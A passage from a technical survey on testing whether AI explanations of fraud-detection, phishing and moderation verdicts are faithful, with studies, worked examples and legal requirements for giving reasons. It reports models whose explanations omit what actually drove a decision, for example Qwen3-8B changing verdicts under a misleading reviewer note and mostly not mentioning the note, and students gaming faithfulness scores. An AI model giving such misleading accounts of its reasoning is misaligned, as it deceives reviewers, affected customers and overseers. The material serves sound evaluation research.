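and a penalty for a broken format. A citation is valid if the cell exists. The support score, which the paper calls faithfulness, is another model's estimate of the probability that the cited cells imply the step. It rose from 0.224 after imitation to 0.826 after reinforcement learning, averaged over six models. Asking models to add citations after they had answered mostly failed, because only 13 percent of the outputs had the required format.

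The answers, however, hardly depended on whether the citations were any good:

| Model and reward | Support score | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, full reward | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Qwen 7B, no reward for support | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 8B, full reward | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Llama 8B, no reward for support | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Models whose citations supported almost nothing answered about as well as the others, so they were probably finding the answers elsewhere in the table. RSAT's last step isn't faithful by construction, because the model can see the whole table when it writes its answer. The shop could come closer to this by showing the final classifier only the cited cells. Even then, the student might cite the device and the address because it had seen the price.

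Citations are still useful because a reviewer can quickly confirm that the cited field contains a new device, even without knowing whether the device affected the classifier's decision.

### Small gains and lost accuracy

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored traces with a version of the early-answering test, which cuts the reasoning short and measures how the probability of the final answer changes. They then tried putting high-scoring traces in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with high scores.

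The table shows results for fine-tuning, with the faithfulness score first and accuracy in parentheses.

| Model and questions | Untuned | Trained on answers alone | Trained on the highest-scoring traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AQuA | 0.61 (43%) | 0.68 (43%) | 0.63 (43%) |
| Llama 3 8B, LogiQA | 0.41 (38%) | 0.65 (44%) | 0.44 (45%) |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.23 (56%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.31 (55%) |
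| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 0.40 (47%) | 0.38 (38%) | 0.51 (43%) |

Ley and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 20 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is the difference between 75 and 55 percent in the third row. The untuned model scored 56 percent, so training on high-scoring traces barely lowered its accuracy, but training on plain answers would have raised it. A shop that chose the traces would therefore still end up with a less accurate model than it could have had.

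On LogiQA, Llama's faithfulness score rose far more after training on answers alone than after training on traces chosen for their high scores. Either the selection didn't work or the score responds to something besides faithfulness. Shifting the activations produced no significant improvement, and the best settings differed between question sets. ConsisGuard instead aligns activations during training, but its developers reported no test of whether the verdict depends on the reasoning afterward.

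### Passing the test used in training

A student model trained to score well on one faithfulness measure may improve only on that measure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several reasoning traces per question and ranked them by one measure. They then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, either on the best traces or on best-worst pairs, and evaluated the models on the other measures.

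Four of the measures came from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with filler. Training on one of these improved another in 45 of 72 combinations on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other. If training had no effect on the other measures, chance alone would produce about 36 improvements on each set. Gains on one test therefore carry over to a similar one only sometimes.

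Training on the erasure test of Tutek and colleagues, which removes a step's content from the model's parameters, improved the other kind of measure more reliably, in 24 of 30 combinations on one set and 23 of 25 on the other. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the erasure test as the training target. The effects were small, though, and even the erasure score rose by only about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

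Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a similar reward on a task that resembles fraud detection in its imbalance. An assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent, and speaking is right about 13 percent of the time. The reward was

R = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dependence" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. With only two options, a correct decision can change only into a wrong one. The bonus therefore pays the model for being wrong without its full reasoning, and a student that recognises an obvious fraud at once would never earn it.

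The bonus didn't measurably improve the decisions. F1 was 0.549 with it and 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions alone, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. These scores don't show whether the reasoning became more faithful. Mendi and Bent also warn that removing the reasoning can switch a model into a different way of answering, so the decision may change regardless of what the reasoning contained.

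Swaroop and colleagues point out that LIFT also improved two measures it didn't train on, one that replaces a step but keeps the later steps fixed, and one that cuts the reasoning short. On StrategyQA, Mistral's score on the second measure rose from 0.21 to 0.64. This is good evidence that the model depends more on its written reasoning in general. But all three measures, including the one used in training, alter the reasoning rather than the question, so they can't detect an influence on the answer that the reasoning leaves out.

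Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that RSAT uses the same scoring model for training and evaluation, and they call for human evaluation. In RSAT's defense, they note that the support score collapses without the support reward, and that answers improved along with the score. But the score would collapse whether the model had learned to support its steps or only to get high scores. The improvement in answers is also weak evidence, because the two models trained without the support reward improved about as much.

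To settle whether training has made a model's explanations faithful, the test has to differ in kind from the training. Jia and colleagues designed one such test. They train a model on mathematics problems without hints, then insert wrong hints into new problems and see whether the answers change. In the shop example, a student trained with SCOTT's method might still have the price rule.

| Test kept out of training | If the explanations are faithful | If the student only learned to follow its text |
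|---|---|---|
| Substitute reasoning for the opposite verdict | Verdict usually changes | Verdict usually changes |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence in the reasoning | Verdict stays | Verdict may change |
| Lower the price from 940 to 640 dollars | If the verdict changes, the explanations mention the price | Verdict changes, and the explanations don't mention the price |
| Add a note that an analyst once suspected the customer | If the verdict changes, the explanation cites the note | Verdict may change without any mention of the note |

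The price edit is the most informative of these, because SCOTT never trains the student to name the details that drove its choice of reasoning. The shop should run the same tests on a student trained by plain imitation on the same orders, and train each version several times, since a single pair of runs can differ by chance. It should also compare the two versions' recall at the false-positive rate it can tolerate. If it uses the price edits to choose among several students, those edits become part of the training, so the final check should edit a different detail, such as the card's country.

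## Fraud detection, where one model may write the reasons and another decide

A fraud filter often combines several models, and one may write the explanation for a decision that another made. The explanation then has to reflect what caused the other model's decision. Fraud data is also difficult to work with because fraud is rare, much of the evidence is in tables and networks of accounts, and fraudsters adapt to the filter.

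### Rare fraud, linked accounts and opponents who adapt

A classifier tested on equal numbers of frauds and honest cases looks more useful than it will be in practice, where fraud is rare. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on transcripts of Korean phone scams in which the caller poses as a prosecutor. Their best model, with 10.8 billion parameters, classified 98 percent of test conversations correctly, compared with 90 percent for a version of GPT-4o. About half of the test conversations were scams, and false alarms made up about 1 percent of the total, so the model flagged about 2 percent of the legitimate conversations. If one call in a thousand were a scam, the same error rates would produce about 20 false alarms for every scam caught. All the legitimate conversations involved a real police officer issuing a summons, so the test gives little evidence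 of how the model would handle legitimate calls from a bank or a relative.

An order can look ordinary until the shop notices that a dozen accounts share its device. A graph represents each order, account or review as a node and each connection, such as a shared device, as an edge. A graph network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and combines it with the vectors of linked nodes, so an order's score can depend on orders several links away. An explanation that describes only the order may therefore leave out the main cause of its score.

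Some methods explain a graph network's decision by highlighting the links that influenced it. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a 2026 paper on graph-based detection, compares the highlighted links with the known links in a laundering scheme. In one example, the best of three models recovered two of the three known links. The paper calls this match faithfulness, but a network can flag a real scheme because of an irrelevant link. An explanation that highlighted that link would be faithful but score badly.

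Unfaithful explanations are especially harmful when fraudsters adapt. The price rule would stop working once fraudsters noticed that 640-dollar orders went through. Because the student's explanations cite devices and addresses rather than the price, the shop's analysts would learn about this weakness only when losses rose. Scammers can also exploit the warnings. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who answers an alert about fake prosecutors by presenting forged court documents.

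### Three arrangements

A single model can read the case, write its reasoning and give the verdict, like the student that judges the 940-dollar order. A language model can also write reasoning that a second model uses, along with other data, to decide. Or the system can compute a score and then have a language model explain it.

| Arrangement | A faithful explanation must identify | Suitable test |
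|---|---|---|
| One model reasons and decides | What drove that model's verdict | Edit the reasoning, then edit the case |
| A second model reads the reasoning and decides | What drove the second model's score | Swap reasoning between cases, then edit the case with the reasoning fixed |
| Score first, explanation afterward | What the score's calculation actually used | Compare each claim with the calculation, then edit the case |

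An explanation written after the score can name the real causes of the decision but can't affect it. The same is true when a student model gives its verdict before its reasons.

### SAFE-QAQ: one model listens, reasons and decides

*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) describes a fraud detector for phone calls, built on a 7-billion-parameter model that processes sound directly. Its decisions can therefore depend on tone of voice and background noise, which a transcript would leave out. The deployed system analyses more than 70,000 calls a day.

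The model first learned from labelled calls with reasoning traces and then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 5 × accuracy + 1 × format

Versions that skipped the imitation stage could also receive a reward for longer reasoning. The reward does not check the content of the reasoning. F1 for detecting fraud rose from 84.78 after imitation to 90.20 after reinforcement learning.

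The developers then shortened the traces. They sampled 16 outputs per call, trained the model on the shortest correct one, and added a penalty for traces longer than 200 tokens. Their comparisons show how loosely the length of the reasoning is related to accuracy:

| Version | Average reasoning tokens | Fraud F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 206 | 90.20 |
| The same, after shortening | 104 | 89.61 |
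| No imitation | 31 | 85.70 |
| No imitation, reward for length | 213 | 86.97 |
| No imitation, after shortening | 74 | 91.42 |

Without imitation, making the reasoning almost seven times as long added only 1.3 points, and the most accurate version wrote 74 tokens. Much of the longer text was evidently unnecessary for the verdict. Testing whether the verdict depended on the remaining text would require editing that text.

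The paper instead grades the reasoning for logical rigour, practical value and expression, none of which measures whether the reasoning is faithful. Reinforcement learning raised the total grade from 6.44 to 8.11 out of 15. DeepSeek-R1, working from transcripts, received a higher grade of 9.94, but its fraud F1 was only 79.25.

For this detector, a tester should change the sound as well as the words, for example by having an actor record the same script in another accent or a calmer voice. If the verdict changes, the reasoning should mention the voice. The paper lists accents among the useful cues its models pick up, so this test could also reveal whether the model flags honest callers because of where they come from.

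*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, tests a language model that recommends whether to escalate money-laundering alerts and cites evidence for each recommendation. The model scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.76 for counterfactual faithfulness, which measures whether small, plausible changes to a case lead to coherent changes in both the recommendation and the rationale. Valid citations therefore don't guarantee that the evidence cited is reliably connected to the decision.

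### FraudCoT: a graph network reads the reasoning and decides

FraudCoT is the method that Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection*, developed for networks of cases that contain text. It works as follows:

1. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, reads a case and the texts linked to it, without the correct label, and writes five traces. Its prompt asks for one or two short points about the case, one or two about its connections, and a prediction. The researchers did this for between 100 and 500 cases.
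2. A trace counts as correct if its prediction matches the label. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learns to imitate the correct traces and to avoid the wrong ones.
3. The student writes a trace for every case in the network, and the system appends it to that case's text.
4. A language model converts the combined text into a vector. A graph network mixes this vector with stored vectors for linked cases and outputs the final score.

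The student's loss, averaged over all traces, is

L = c × [−log P(r | x)] + λ × (1 − c) × [−log(1 − P(r | x))]

Here x is the prompt, including the linked texts, r is a trace, and c is 1 if the trace is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first part falls as a correct trace becomes more likely, and the second falls as a wrong trace becomes less likely.

Li and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 10 and 100, and 100 worked best. A large weight helps because the student usually gives wrong traces a low probability already, so the unweighted penalty is small. At a probability of 0.01, that penalty is only 0.01, while the loss for a correct trace is 4.6. Multiplying the penalty by 100 brings it to about 1.

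Taken literally, the formula uses the probability of a whole trace. Sixty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about one in 650,000, so even a weight of 100 would have almost no effect. Li and colleagues discuss token probabilities, so they presumably apply the penalty to each token. That would also penalize true statements in wrong traces. If the teacher correctly notes a new device but wrongly concludes that the order is legitimate, the student learns to avoid both the observation and the conclusion.

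The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores about the percentage of cases that are positive. The promotion-abuse data covers 371,464 nodes and comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

| Method | ByteDance promotion abuse | Amazon video reviews | Amazon music reviews |
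|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B alone | 35.75 | 51.51 | 45.80 |
| TAPE (language model and graph network) | 67.21 | 79.28 | 81.99 |
| ConsisGAD (no language model) | 68.82 | 82.75 | 82.90 |
| FraudCoT | 73.65 | 84.10 | 84.49 |

FraudCoT beat ConsisGAD, the best method without a language model, by 4.8 points on promotion abuse and by about 1.5 points on each set of reviews. The review datasets label reviews as helpful or unhelpful, and an unhelpful review isn't necessarily fraudulent, so the evidence about fraud comes from one private dataset, on promotion abuse. The relative gain over ConsisGAD on that dataset is 7 percent, less than the improvement of up to 8.8 percent reported in the paper's summary.

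Li and colleagues call the student's reasoning faithful but report no test of this. Performance fell when they retrained the system without the distilled reasoning, so the text helps the graph network. But that experiment compares two differently trained systems, so it doesn't show whether the reasons given for a particular case affected that case's score.

The graph network could benefit from the student's text without using the reasons in it. In the paper's example, the student's output ends with "Prediction: Unhelpful". If the system appends this line with the rest, the network can rely on that verdict alone.

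The network's decision can also depend on information missing from the student's explanation. The network receives the case's original text and the vectors of linked cases, and the student may not have read all of this input. Those vectors include the student's traces about the linked cases. The network could therefore block an order partly because of what the student wrote about someone else's order, while the explanation for the blocked order mentions only a new device.

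### Swapping explanations on the 940-dollar order

Suppose the shop builds a system like FraudCoT, and the system gives the 940-dollar order a fraud score of 0.91. The student's trace lists the new device and the distant address and ends with the prediction "fraud". The shop replaces this trace with one from an approved order, which lists a familiar device and a home address and ends with the prediction "legitimate". It then reruns the graph network, leaving the order's data and the linked orders unchanged. Next, it repeats the test with the same borrowed reasons but changes the prediction at the end to "fraud".

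These are invented scores for three possible networks:

| Trace attached to the order | Network ignores the text | Network uses only the prediction | Network uses the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| From an approved order | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| From an approved order, prediction changed to "fraud" | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The first swap alone can't distinguish the last two networks, because it changes both the reasons and the prediction. If the shop finds that its network uses only the prediction, it can remove the prediction line from every trace and retrain.

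The borrowed trace contradicts the order's data, which lists a new device, and the network may respond to that contradiction. As a control, the shop should also borrow a trace from another blocked order with a new device and a distant address, to measure how much unfamiliar text alone changes the score.

The shop can then keep the original trace and edit the order. Suppose lowering the price to 640 dollars reduces the score from 0.91 to 0.25. The trace did not change, so the graph network must get the price from somewhere other than the trace. If the shop then lets the student write a new trace for the cheaper order and the score falls further, to 0.08, the price also affects the score through the text. The shop could test the network's remaining source of information by removing the links to other orders one at a time. A single model that reasons and decides allows similar edits, but here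 the shop can edit the graph network's inputs without making the student continue from altered text.

### CyberCane: the explanation comes after the score

CyberCane, a phishing filter by Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, scores each email by its similarity to known phishing. A set of fixed rules, covering signs such as urgent language and suspicious links, can raise the score:

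score = max(n, 0.7n + 0.3p)

Here n measures similarity to the closest known attacks, and p is 0 if the rules classify the email as harmless, 0.6 if they flag it for review and 1 if they classify it as phishing. After the verdict, a language model writes short claims based on the email, the rules that fired and the similar attacks, and its text never affects the verdict.

Hakim and colleagues set CyberCane's threshold to flag 1 percent of legitimate emails in an older public collection. On newer emails, the filter flagged 5.4 percent of the legitimate ones and caught 86.4 percent of the phishing. Under the same conditions, classifiers trained on both kinds of email flagged 20.2 to 22.9 percent of legitimate emails. CyberCane's score doesn't depend on examples of legitimate email, but its threshold does. When the researchers set the threshold using messages from a single academic mailing list,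 the share of legitimate emails flagged rose to 26.9 percent.

The phishing filter was also tested against attackers who adapt. Having a language model rewrite the emails barely changed the filter's recall, but adding an equal amount of harmless text cut recall from 86.4 to 51.7 percent. A version that scores each email in segments kept recall at 71.7 percent.

A program checks the written claims against the stored evidence. For example, a quoted phrase must occur in the email, and a similarity value must match the recorded one. The checker rejected all 30 wrong explanations in a test set and accepted all nine correct claims. An older keyword-based checker had accepted five of the wrong explanations.

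A human annotator read 260 sentences from explanations of 60 emails and marked 69.2 percent as supported and 28.8 percent as contradicted. Of the 260 sentences, 213 only restated a recorded fact. A program could confirm 212 of those, including 60 that the annotator had marked as contradicted. Correcting the labels raised the supported share to 92.7 percent overall, but it was only 61.7 percent among the 47 sentences that required judgement.

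In this arrangement, an explanation has to be accurate about the system as well as the email. One explanation wrongly said that a rule had detected the word "urgent". The word was in the email's subject line, but the rule reads only the body.

An explanation may make a supported claim about something that didn't affect the score. Suppose an email has a similarity of 0.80, and the rules flag it for review because of urgent language and a shortened link. The second expression in the formula is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, which is below 0.80, so the rules add nothing to the score. An explanation that cites the urgency rule would still pass the evidence check, because the rule did fire. A stricter checker would recalculate the score without each cited rule. It still wouldn't explain the similarity, which comes from a neural network and may reflect the same urgent words.

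### Putting feature attributions into words

Many systems that score first calculate feature attributions, which estimate how much each field contributed to a score. The most common method is SHAP. It adds the fields in different orders and averages how much the score changes when each one is added. Suppose the score is 0.01 with neither the price nor the device known, 0.70 with the price alone, 0.05 with the device alone and 0.90 with both:

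price = ½ [(0.70 − 0.01) + (0.90 − 0.05)] = 0.77

device = ½ [(0.05 − 0.01) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0.12

The two contributions add up to 0.89, the full rise in the score. A language model can then turn these contributions into prose. *ChequeMark*, a 2026 system for detecting fraudulent cheque deposits, does this for fraud officers. It also calculates how much the fraud probability changes when it removes each linked account.

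Converting SHAP values into words can introduce errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP values behind each of 400 unfavourable decisions about matters such as credit and employment. They checked whether each narrative correctly stated which way a feature had pushed the decision.

| Model | Correct direction, German credit data | Correct direction, all four datasets |
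|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

In 86 percent of the errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal, which the researchers call a plausible falsehood. For example, having no checking account counted in applicants' favour in the German data, but it sounds like a risk, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. The two small models misdescribed more than half of all favourable features in this way, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A team that uses a small model to write explanations should therefore expect this error and test for it.

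Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one such failure. Their system gave a loan applicant a 94 percent probability of default, mainly because the loan was as large as the applicant's annual income. A 2.7-billion-parameter model, instructed to use only the supplied factors, wrote that age, income and the loan's purpose had raised the risk, although all three had lowered it. It did not mention the size of the loan. This single case shows that instructions alone are not enough to prevent such failures, but it can't show how common they are.

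Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: every feature in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match the one supplied, and the text must include the largest factor. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a 2026 paper on correcting such texts, describes a program that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and reports mismatches with the SHAP table.

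These checks assume that the attributions are right, but different attribution methods can give different results. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and another method, LIME, shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh under SHAP. Past defaults ranked near the bottom under SHAP, apparently because the loan's grade already reflected them. A narrative for the applicant could match the attributions perfectly and still leave out that an old default had led to the poor grade.

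### When a language model explains its own scores

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. It separately asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answer with the model's SHAP values, which attribute a prediction to its input features. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, where chance is 33 percent. Also asking for a short rationale raised agreement by 2 to 8 points for all four models.

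Agreement was also low between the language models and LightGBM, a standard classifier built from decision trees. On average, their attributions had the same direction for only 55 to 60 percent of features. A shop therefore can't save computation by using a tree model's attributions to explain a language model's verdicts. Calculating attributions on the language model took about 440 runs per case with 21 features, which may be practical for an audit but not for every order.

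A related study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), found closer agreement on two important features of LendingClub loans, with one clear exception. Gemma-2-9B answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, as a lender would expect. But according to its SHAP values, high ratios raised its estimate of the likelihood of repayment.

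Both studies asked about features in general, not about the reasons for a particular verdict. None of the models had been trained on the task or on reasoning traces. In the three-task study, the models also predicted poorly, so their attributions may be noisy. The results are a reason to check a fraud-detection student model's explanations against its attributions, but they don't show how often the two would disagree.

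If, for example, SHAP attributes the classifier's decision to the price but the written explanation cites the device and the address, the shop can check which is right by changing the price and running the classifier again.

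## Using the explanation with reviewers, affected people and regulators

A shop that has tested its student model's explanations still has to decide who may read them and for what purpose. The table shows what happens when different readers act on the explanation of the $940 order. That explanation cites a new device and a distant address, although the verdict was based on the price.

| Use | What the explanation needs | Result for the 940-dollar order |
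|---|---|---|
| Pointing a reviewer to evidence | Grounding: the cited facts are in the case | The reviewer can check both details and call the customer |
| Telling the customer why the shop refused the order | The real reason | The customer tries again from a familiar device, and the shop blocks the order again |
| Finding faults in the model | Faithfulness, with no important cause missing | Engineers study how the student treats devices, and the price rule stays |
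| Recording how the shop applied its policy | Agreement between policy, reasoning and verdict | The record looks right, although the student relied on the price |

An unfaithful explanation can still help a reviewer who checks the facts and decides separately, but not one who accepts nearly every verdict without checking. Even if every stated fact is true, an explanation can also mislead by leaving out others, such as that the account is three years old. To reduce that risk, the shop can have an ordinary program display the same fields for every order beside the student's text.

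Telling customers the real reason is awkward when fraudsters can use it. If the shop announced that it distrusts orders between 900 and 1,000 dollars, fraudsters would spend 890. Where the law allows, the shop can say less, for example that an automated check stopped the order and that the customer can ask for a person to review it. This is better than falsely blaming the device, because honest customers would act on the false reason.

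A record of how a model applied a policy can be useful even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to justify their verdicts on 1,000 posts by quoting it. They divided the policy into 177 rules, and two open-weight models each left about half of them uncited. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a platform that expects a rule to matter and never sees it cited should write test cases for it.

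When the two models gave a post the same label, they cited similar rules (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the model that chose "rude" more often cited the definition of rudeness, while the other more often cited the exceptions to it. The rules may have led the models to different labels, or each model may have chosen a rule to suit its label. In either case, the disagreements show the platform where its policy can support two answers.

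### What explanations do to people's judgement

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested whether a model's reasoning helps people recognise scam messages. Its 78 participants judged eight written conversations, half of them scams. One group worked unaided, and the other also saw a model's conclusion and reasons. The unaided group was right 95.1 percent of the time and the assisted group 93.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

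The unaided group had little room to improve, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit. It also can't separate the effects of the reasons and the verdict, because the unaided group saw neither. Some participants still found the text helpful, especially those who correctly judged a fake job offer. A platform therefore shouldn't treat reviewers' approval of the explanations as evidence that the explanations improve their decisions.

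In a companion experiment, the same people judged conversations with or without a scam score and a prediction of the scammer's next message. Accuracy was 89.6 percent without this help and 95.2 percent with it. For the fake job offer, the figures were 64 percent and 95 percent. But Tan and colleagues had set the scores by hand to match the correct answers, so the result shows that people can benefit from perfect advice but doesn't show how they respond to wrong advice.

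Explanations can increase over-reliance, which is following a model's advice when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

A shop can measure this with its own reviewers. Suppose it selects 200 correct verdicts and 200 wrong ones, and shows one group of reviewers the verdict alone and another group the verdict with its explanation. These results are invented:

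| | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that reviewers accept | 170 (85%) | 180 (90%) |
| Wrong verdicts that reviewers accept | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |

Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how often the student is right about the cases that reach reviewers. If 90 percent of its verdicts are correct, the explanation leads to 45 more correct decisions and 15 more wrong ones per 1,000 cases. But fraud reviewers mostly see flagged orders, and even at the low false-positive rate in the earlier example, only 44 percent of those were fraudulent. The same explanation would then lead to 22 more correct decisions and 84 more wrong ones per 1,000 flagged orders. The shop would do better to show these reviewers the evidence without the argument, or to have them record a decision before they read the argument.

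### When a reviewer's note changes the verdict

Reviewers can also influence the model. Some platforms let a reviewer comment on a model's verdict and then have the model judge the case again. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the comment is wrong. Each model first judged whether a post was hateful. It then received an invented reviewer's note arguing against the correct label and gave a new verdict. The table shows each model's accuracy on a collection of social-media posts, with the kind of note that lowered its accuracy most.

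| Model | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 22% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were about equally accurate at first, so the difference could not be predicted from ordinary accuracy. In most settings, the notes more easily caused these four models to label harmless posts hateful than to label hateful posts harmless. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the opposite weakness.

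Lu and colleagues then gave Qwen3-8B its first verdict, the note and its final verdict, and asked it to explain its decision. In some explanations, the model attributed the change in verdict to the note. In others, it reinterpreted the post and cited evidence for the new verdict without mentioning the change.

The kind of note made a large difference. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, where notes argued for a different standard of what counts as hateful, the model's explanation acknowledged the note's influence in 7.9 percent of cases and reinterpreted the post in 33.9 percent. So about four in five of its changed verdicts came with an explanation that left out the note's influence. On the social-media collection, where notes also offered a misleading reading of the post, the model acknowledged the influence in 60.5 percent of cases and kept its verdict in 29 percent. These figures come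 from one model, which was not a distilled classifier and wrote its explanations only after giving its verdicts.

Suppose a reviewer insists that "Such peaceful neighbours, as we all know" is sincere. The student changes its verdict to harmless and explains that the commenter is welcoming the group. Anyone who later reads only that explanation will not know that the reviewer's note produced it. The platform should therefore store the first verdict and its explanation, the note, and the revised verdict as separate entries.

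Telling Qwen3-8B to ignore the note and judge afresh raised its accuracy from 22 to 44 percent, still far below the original 76. Honest notes can correct real mistakes, so the platform shouldn't discard them, but it can send disagreements to a second person instead of asking the model to settle them.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, several laws in the European Union and the United States give people a right to reasons for certain decisions. They differ in which decisions they cover and in how explicitly they require the actual reasons.

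When a platform removes or hides a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles the user to a clear and specific statement of reasons. The platform must state the facts and circumstances it relied on, whether it used automation, which rule the post breaks and why, and how to appeal.

Article 17 thus requires both a justification and an account of what happened. If the student flagged the comment about the neighbours because of the group's name, a statement about sarcasm might correctly explain why the comment breaks the rule, but it would misstate the facts the platform relied on. On a plain reading, a fluent but unfaithful explanation meets only part of Article 17, and the user could not tell. If a reviewer independently decides that the comment is sarcastic, the statement should give the reviewer's reasons.

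**Automated decisions in the EU.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system makes a decision about them without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A permanent ban from a shop is more likely to count as significant than one blocked order.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and an Austrian court found this insufficient.

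According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. An unfaithful explanation fails this test even if it reads well. Providing only the algorithm isn't enough either, because most people could not understand it. A detailed account of every step is also insufficient, according to a summary of the ruling on the legal site datenrecht.ch.

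The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual edit provides this information. If a customer asks about the 940-dollar order, the shop can rerun it with one detail changed at a time and report that it would have passed at 640 dollars. To do this months later, the shop has to keep the exact input the student received and the version of the student that classified it.

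The shop can't withhold all information by calling its rule a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. These rules may change. In July 2026, EU legislators were still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

**High-risk systems in the EU.** The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the "actual" reasons, but an unfaithful explanation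 would probably fail. If the price settled the decision, for example, an explanation that omits the price hardly gives the main elements.

People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, as the Austrian social ministry notes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025). An explanation that gives a false reason would lead them to contest the wrong point.

Article 86 will rarely apply to the classifiers discussed here. It relies on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The list has no general entry for content moderation.

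People can probably use the Article 86 right only from December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendment kept that date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. But the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which formally applies now but depends on that classification. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030.

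Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is the most explicit about requiring the actual reasons for a decision. A lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet internal standards. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal factor even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

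An unfaithful explanation fails this standard, however long or persuasive it is, because it gives the wrong factors. A short list of the right factors is enough, since the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. Regulation B generally doesn't treat a declined card payment at checkout as a refusal of credit. But if the shop offered its own instalment loans, and the student model rejected an application because the amount was 940 dollars, the notice would have to give the amount as a reason.

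### How many edited cases an audit needs

An audit estimates a rate from a sample, so the result has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n cases, the 95 percent margin is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

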